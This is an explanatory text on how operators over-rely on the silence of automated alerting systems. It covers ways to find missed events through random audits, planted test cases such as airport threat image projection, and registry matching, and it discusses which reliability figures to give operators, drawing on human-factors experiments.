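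A single discovered miss can be enough to break this confidence. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar spacecraft simulation with 23 engineering students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. After each training unit, the experimenter went over these students' fault records with them to make sure they noticed both misses.

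In the 100-minute test that followed, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no fault, compared with about 14 for those who had only received the warning. The aid worked correctly for nine faults. When it missed the tenth, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to respond before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of the others. When the aid missed another fault later, the failure rate was 22% among students who had only received the warning and 18% among the others.

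The percentages come from only about ten people in each group, but the large change after the first miss suggests that a general warning affects behaviour much less than discovering a miss does. However, a student who overlooked a fault could soon see the cabin's readings go far out of range. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed gets no such signal, and so may go on behaving like the students who had received only the warning.

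An early failure can keep people checking an automated system even after their trust in it recovers. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start needed about 20 correct ones before their trust recovered, but they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings until the end of the session. Only 4.5% of them accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of students who had not seen an early failure. But a wrong diagnosis is easier to discover than a miss, because the repair fails and the warning light stays red.

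A discovered miss also seems to affect only the kind of checking that could have caught it. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students whose aid had missed faults during training were no better than the others at catching a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About three quarters of all students accepted it. This narrow effect is useful if the aid's diagnoses are more reliable than its alarms. It also means that an operator who has discovered many of System B's false alarms may have learned nothing about how closely to watch it when it is silent.

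After finding a first miss, the operator also has to estimate how many others they have not seen. Suppose System B's operator has let their checks fall to 0.1% of silences and finds one miss among the ten they checked. Dividing by ten gives a miss rate of 10%, about eleven times too high, while dividing by all 9,880 silences gives 0.01%, about ninety times too low. An operator who believes the higher figure will probably check many more silences and, within a few hundred checks, see that it was too high. One who believes the lower figure will see no reason to check more, and so is unlikely to discover the error.

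## Ways to find misses and show them to operators

An organisation can search for misses itself instead of relying on operators to notice them. It can check a random sample of cases that raised no alert, plant test events among the real cases, or compare the system's log with what happened later. It also has to tell operators what it finds, because a miss known only to the quality department cannot change how closely operators watch.

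### Random audits of silences

In a random audit, a computer draws silences by lot and someone finds out whether each was correct. A second radiologist might reread a mammogram, or an analyst might go through an hour of network traffic that raised no alert. If a share m of the silences are misses, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − m)ⁿ. The number of checks that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss is therefore:

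n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For System B, with 90 misses in 9,880 silences, n is about 328. For System A, with 10 in 9,720, it is about 2,900. The better system is harder to audit because its misses are rarer. If events were ten times rarer, both numbers would rise about tenfold. The formula assumes that the system keeps producing silences. For a closed batch of 9,720 silences from System A, about 2,500 checks would be enough, since they would cover about a quarter of the batch.

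Suppose an auditor checks 300 silences and finds no misses. If 1% of all silences were misses, an audit of this size would find none only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 / n after n clean checks. The auditor cannot conclude that the share is zero, or even below 0.5%, and System B would pass this audit 6% of the time.

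A limit of 1% also allows a low hit rate. In 9,880 silences it allows about 99 misses, and a system with 110 hits and 99 misses has a hit rate of 53%. To show that such a system catches at least 90% of events, the organisation would need about 2,400 checks that found no misses. The estimate remains rough even when the audit finds misses. If 988 random checks of B found nine, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses would run from about 41 to 171, which corresponds to a hit rate between 39% and 73%.

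This assumes that the auditor recognises every miss. An auditor who recognises only half of them can set the limit no lower than 2% after 300 clean checks, and a device that never sounded would also be wrong in 2% of its silences. A software update halfway through the audit also raises the limit to 2%, because only 150 of the checks then apply to the new version. Auditors may also search less carefully if they know that the system found nothing. The organisation can prevent this by mixing the sampled silences with cases that raised an alert.

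An audit can save more than it costs if it finds events in time to prevent losses. In the earlier example, an inspection costs one unit and prevents a loss of 500 if there is an event. The 328 checks of B would find three misses on average and save about 1,500 units. The 2,900 checks of A would also find three on average and save the same amount, so the organisation would pay a net cost of about 1,400 units to learn that A is good. When a radiologist rereads last year's mammograms, much of the harm may already have happened, and most of the money spent then yields only information.

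Auditors may prefer to check the silences that look wrong because this finds more misses per hour, but it biases the estimate of total misses unless someone corrects for it. Suppose 1,000 of B's silences had scores just below the threshold, and these include 60 of the 90 misses. An auditor checks a random 300 of these and 300 of the other 8,880, which would typically uncover 18 misses near the threshold and one elsewhere. Applying the overall rate of 19 in 600 to all the silences would give an estimate of 313 misses. Scaling up each group separately gives 60 near the threshold and about 30 elsewhere, which matches the actual total of 90.

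The auditor can therefore concentrate on suspicious cases as long as the chance of picking each silence is known, which the Begg and Greenes correction also requires. The 600 checks in this example produce 19 misses to show to operators, while 600 random checks would produce five or six. If the auditor chose cases on an unrecorded hunch, the result cannot be scaled.

### Planted test cases

When real events are too rare to reveal many misses, an organisation can plant fake ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. In the usual procedure, described in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the software adds a fictional threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns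 immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

Screeners also learn about close to 100% of the planted threats they miss. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears if the screener has not found the threat within a set time.

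These are the screener's misses, however, because the X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic explosive detection. When a machine does have an alerting system, the timing of the planted image determines what it tests. If software adds the image to the screen after the system has analysed the bag, it tests only the operator, who may then wrongly blame the system for giving no alert. If the image is added before the analysis, it tests the system, or the system and operator together if the operator then handles the bag as usual.

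A test of the system and operator together should record the system's output separately from the operator's decision, because different combinations of the two can produce the same catch rate. System B and its operator would catch about 90% of planted events if the operator found 78% of those that B missed. A much better system could also reach 90% with an operator who never looked at anything it left unmarked.

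Planted events measure the hit rate more precisely than an audit does, because every one of them is an event. With 100 planted events, an organisation could narrow B's hit rate to a range of about 20 percentage points, compared with 34 points from the audit of 988 silences. But the result applies only to events similar to the planted ones.

Planted events can also make operators overestimate how often silence is wrong. If an organisation added 200 planted events to B's 10,000 cases, B would miss about 90 of them as well as the 90 real ones. An operator who counted both would conclude that 1.8% of B's silences were wrong, twice the real rate of 0.9%. This may help keep the operator alert, but the organisation should leave planted events out of any figure it gives for the system's NPV.

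Individual scores need many planted images, because some images are easier than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of them, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They split each screener's images into two comparable halves and correlated the two hit rates across screeners. From this they calculated the score's reliability, meaning the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between screeners. With k times as many images, a reliability of r becomes:

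k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and 159 gave 0.8. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so screeners' scores differed little. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored images, but the data cannot show which.

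To test whether the scores predicted how well screeners detect real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item past the checkpoint in a bag. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. The scores can identify stronger and weaker screeners, but a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

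One reason is that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, as when a bomb was tilted in a tray where the laptop and belt lay flat, and screeners found these threats more easily. In other images the threat seemed to pass through a solid object. This had no measurable effect on detection, perhaps because a screener has to notice the threat before seeing that its position is impossible.

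The researchers estimate that the odd angles lowered the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered more. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out the emptier, tidier bags, which someone smuggling a bomb would probably not choose. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest planting fewer threats in such bags, which would also reduce the odd angles. Tests of software need extra care because a program might react to traces of the editing that people do not notice.

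The feedback can itself create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see no threats except planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contained no planted image. They recommend frequent covert tests as well. These cost more because someone has to carry a real object through the checkpoint, but the airport they studied discussed each result with the screeners involved.

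Someone also has to collect the results. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent complete results from threat image projection to the national database, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. This limited how much the Transportation Security Administration could use the results to improve training.

### Matching silences to later outcomes

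An organisation can also start from a list of events taken from another source, such as a cancer registry, hospital diagnoses or disputed card payments, and look up what the system did in each case. Researchers found the Epic Sepsis Model's misses at Michigan Medicine this way. One search covers all the cases in which the system gave no alert, while an audit can check only a sample of them.

This is possible only if the system has recorded the cases in which it raised no alert. Each record should include the score, threshold, software version and name of the operator on duty. The organisation should also decide beforehand how long after such a case an event still counts as a miss. If it decides afterwards, it can choose whichever period makes the system look best.

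The search can find a miss only if the event is on the list. If a registry contained 72 of B's 90 misses, B's hit rate would appear to be 60% instead of 55%. If it contained nine, the hit rate would appear to be 92%, and the search would not have corrected the estimate.

A random audit can show how much the registry leaves out. Suppose an audit of a tenth of B's silences finds nine misses, six of which are also in the registry. The registry then seems to contain about two thirds of all misses, so if it lists 60, the full number is about 60 × 9 / 6, or 90. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. With only nine misses in the audit, the estimate is imprecise, but the organisation knows that there were at least 60. It can also examine the three misses that the registry lacked and find out why they were left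 out.

The organisation then has to show each missed case to the person who relied on the absence of an alert. For example, a radiologist could be given the original mammogram with the software's output, mixed in with mammograms of women who stayed healthy, and learn which was which only after reading them all. This limits the effect of hindsight. Including healthy cases also reminds the radiologist that the software is usually right when it gives no alert.

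Hospitals may need permission to share patient records, and a bank's claims department would have to tell its fraud analysts about each disputed payment. If managers use the returned cases to punish people, operators will have a reason to argue that a missed event was undetectable. Delay is harder to fix. A case that comes back after two years can improve the estimate of the hit rate, but it cannot keep operators alert in the meantime. Planted tests and audits done promptly are better for keeping them alert.

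### Telling operators how reliable a system is

An organisation that knows how often a system misses events can tell the operators, but it matters which figure it gives them. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested three kinds of figure with 60 students at the University of Michigan. The students steered simulated drones and could switch to another display to search photographs for a person. A detector called out "Danger" when it identified someone and otherwise stayed silent. Each student used a less accurate detector for 50 trials and a more accurate one for another 50.

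A third of the students knew the detector's overall accuracy, a third knew its PPV and NPV, and a third knew its hit rate and the share of harmless cases in which it was silent. Du and colleagues counted how often students relied completely on the detector's silence, neither reporting a threat nor looking at the photographs.

| Figures the students knew | Less accurate detector | Relied on silence | More accurate detector | Relied on silence |
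|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

Students who knew the PPV and NPV relied on silence most. Both these students and those who knew the overall accuracy had higher total scores than students who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates, because they spent more time steering. All three groups trusted the detector about equally and detected threats about equally well.

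The NPV is easier to use because it directly answers the question an operator has during a silence. To work it out from a hit rate H and a correct-rejection rate C, the operator also needs the base rate p:

NPV = (1 − p) × C / ((1 − p) × C + p × (1 − H))

The researchers did not tell the students the base rate, which was 30%, so those who knew only H and C had to guess it and then do a calculation that most people find difficult.

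Du and colleagues assume that with an NPV of 92%, students should ideally have relied on 92% of silences. This standard is doubtful because, if a student cannot tell which silences are wrong, looking is worthwhile either during every silence or during none. With the less accurate detector, looking during a silence would have gained about 0.3 points on average and taken time away from steering, which was worth up to 10 points per trial. The best policy may well have been never to look, so the conclusion that the NPV helped probably still holds.

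However, the experiment tested a correction for too little reliance. The detectors were prone to false alarms, and students who weren't given the predictive values checked silences that were nearly always right. With a miss-prone system, showing the NPV could increase operators' reliance on silence when the aim is to reduce it. System B's NPV is 99.09%, but a device that never sounded would have an NPV of 98%. Operators of B should therefore also be told that it catches only 55 of every 100 events.

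Schuler's (2024) dissertation from the same university, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, used a similar task with a detector whose silences were wrong a quarter of the time. Before starting, a third of the 78 students knew nothing about its reliability, a third had seen its PPV and NPV as percentages, and a third had seen them as frequencies. Average reliance on silence did not differ significantly between the groups. But in the last quarter of the experiment, 10 of the 26 students who had seen frequencies followed what Schuler classes as an extreme strategy of blind reliance, compared with five who had seen percentages and four who had seen no figures.

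Accurate information about misses thus led more people to stop checking. They may have been right to stop, since they also had a steering task and their total scores were no worse. An organisation that publishes a miss rate to make its operators more careful should still expect some of them to take it as a reason to check less.

Users may get a figure for false alarms but only a vague statement about misses, as happened in an experiment by Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy adults looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that was right 83% of the time. In every 100 images, the aid made 6 false alarms and 11 misses at one setting, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses at the other. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and gave them a false-alarm percentage, but about misses they said only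 that the aid might detect more or fewer mines. They described the percentages as shares of all images, although they were shares of the images without a mine, so the informed participants could have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

The informed group trusted the aid more, even though it had learned mostly about the aid's errors. A false alarm may do less damage to trust if people expect it. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from harmless objects. Neither group trusted the aid less at the setting with more misses, where about one silence in five was wrong instead of one in nine. Participants got no feedback on their decisions while using the aid, so they may not have known how many mines it missed. Because nobody was given a figure for misses, the experiment cannot show whether such a figure would have made people more careful when the aid was silent.

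Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether feedback after every decision could correct misplaced confidence. They had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones by the length of a bar. Half used an aid with a PPV and NPV of 90%, which did better than the students did alone. The other half used an aid with a PPV and NPV of 70%, which did worse. All of them practised with feedback, and then half of the students did 200 trials with feedback and the other half did 200 without it.

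With the better aid, feedback led students to follow its alerts and silences more closely. Their sensitivity rose from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the aid's own 2.6. With the worse aid, their sensitivity was 1.6 with or without feedback, below the 1.8 students achieved unaided. They would have done better to ignore the aid, but feedback did not lead them to rely on it less. If anything, they relied on its silences slightly more. Feedback had no significant effect on trust ratings with either aid, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it increased trust.

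The worse aid was wrong 30% of the times it stayed silent, so this experiment came closest of the four to testing a way to reduce excessive reliance on silence, and the method did not work. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people feel they should take some of an assistant's advice whatever its quality, much as they would with a colleague. The feedback also concerned the student's own answer, and after a wrong one it did not mention that the aid had been silent and the student had gone along with it.

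Going over the misses in person worked better in the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, described earlier, where it led students to check more when the alarm was silent. Nobody has shown that this works for radiologists or security guards over months. But an organisation that has already found nine misses in an audit could go through all nine in person with its operators for little extra effort.
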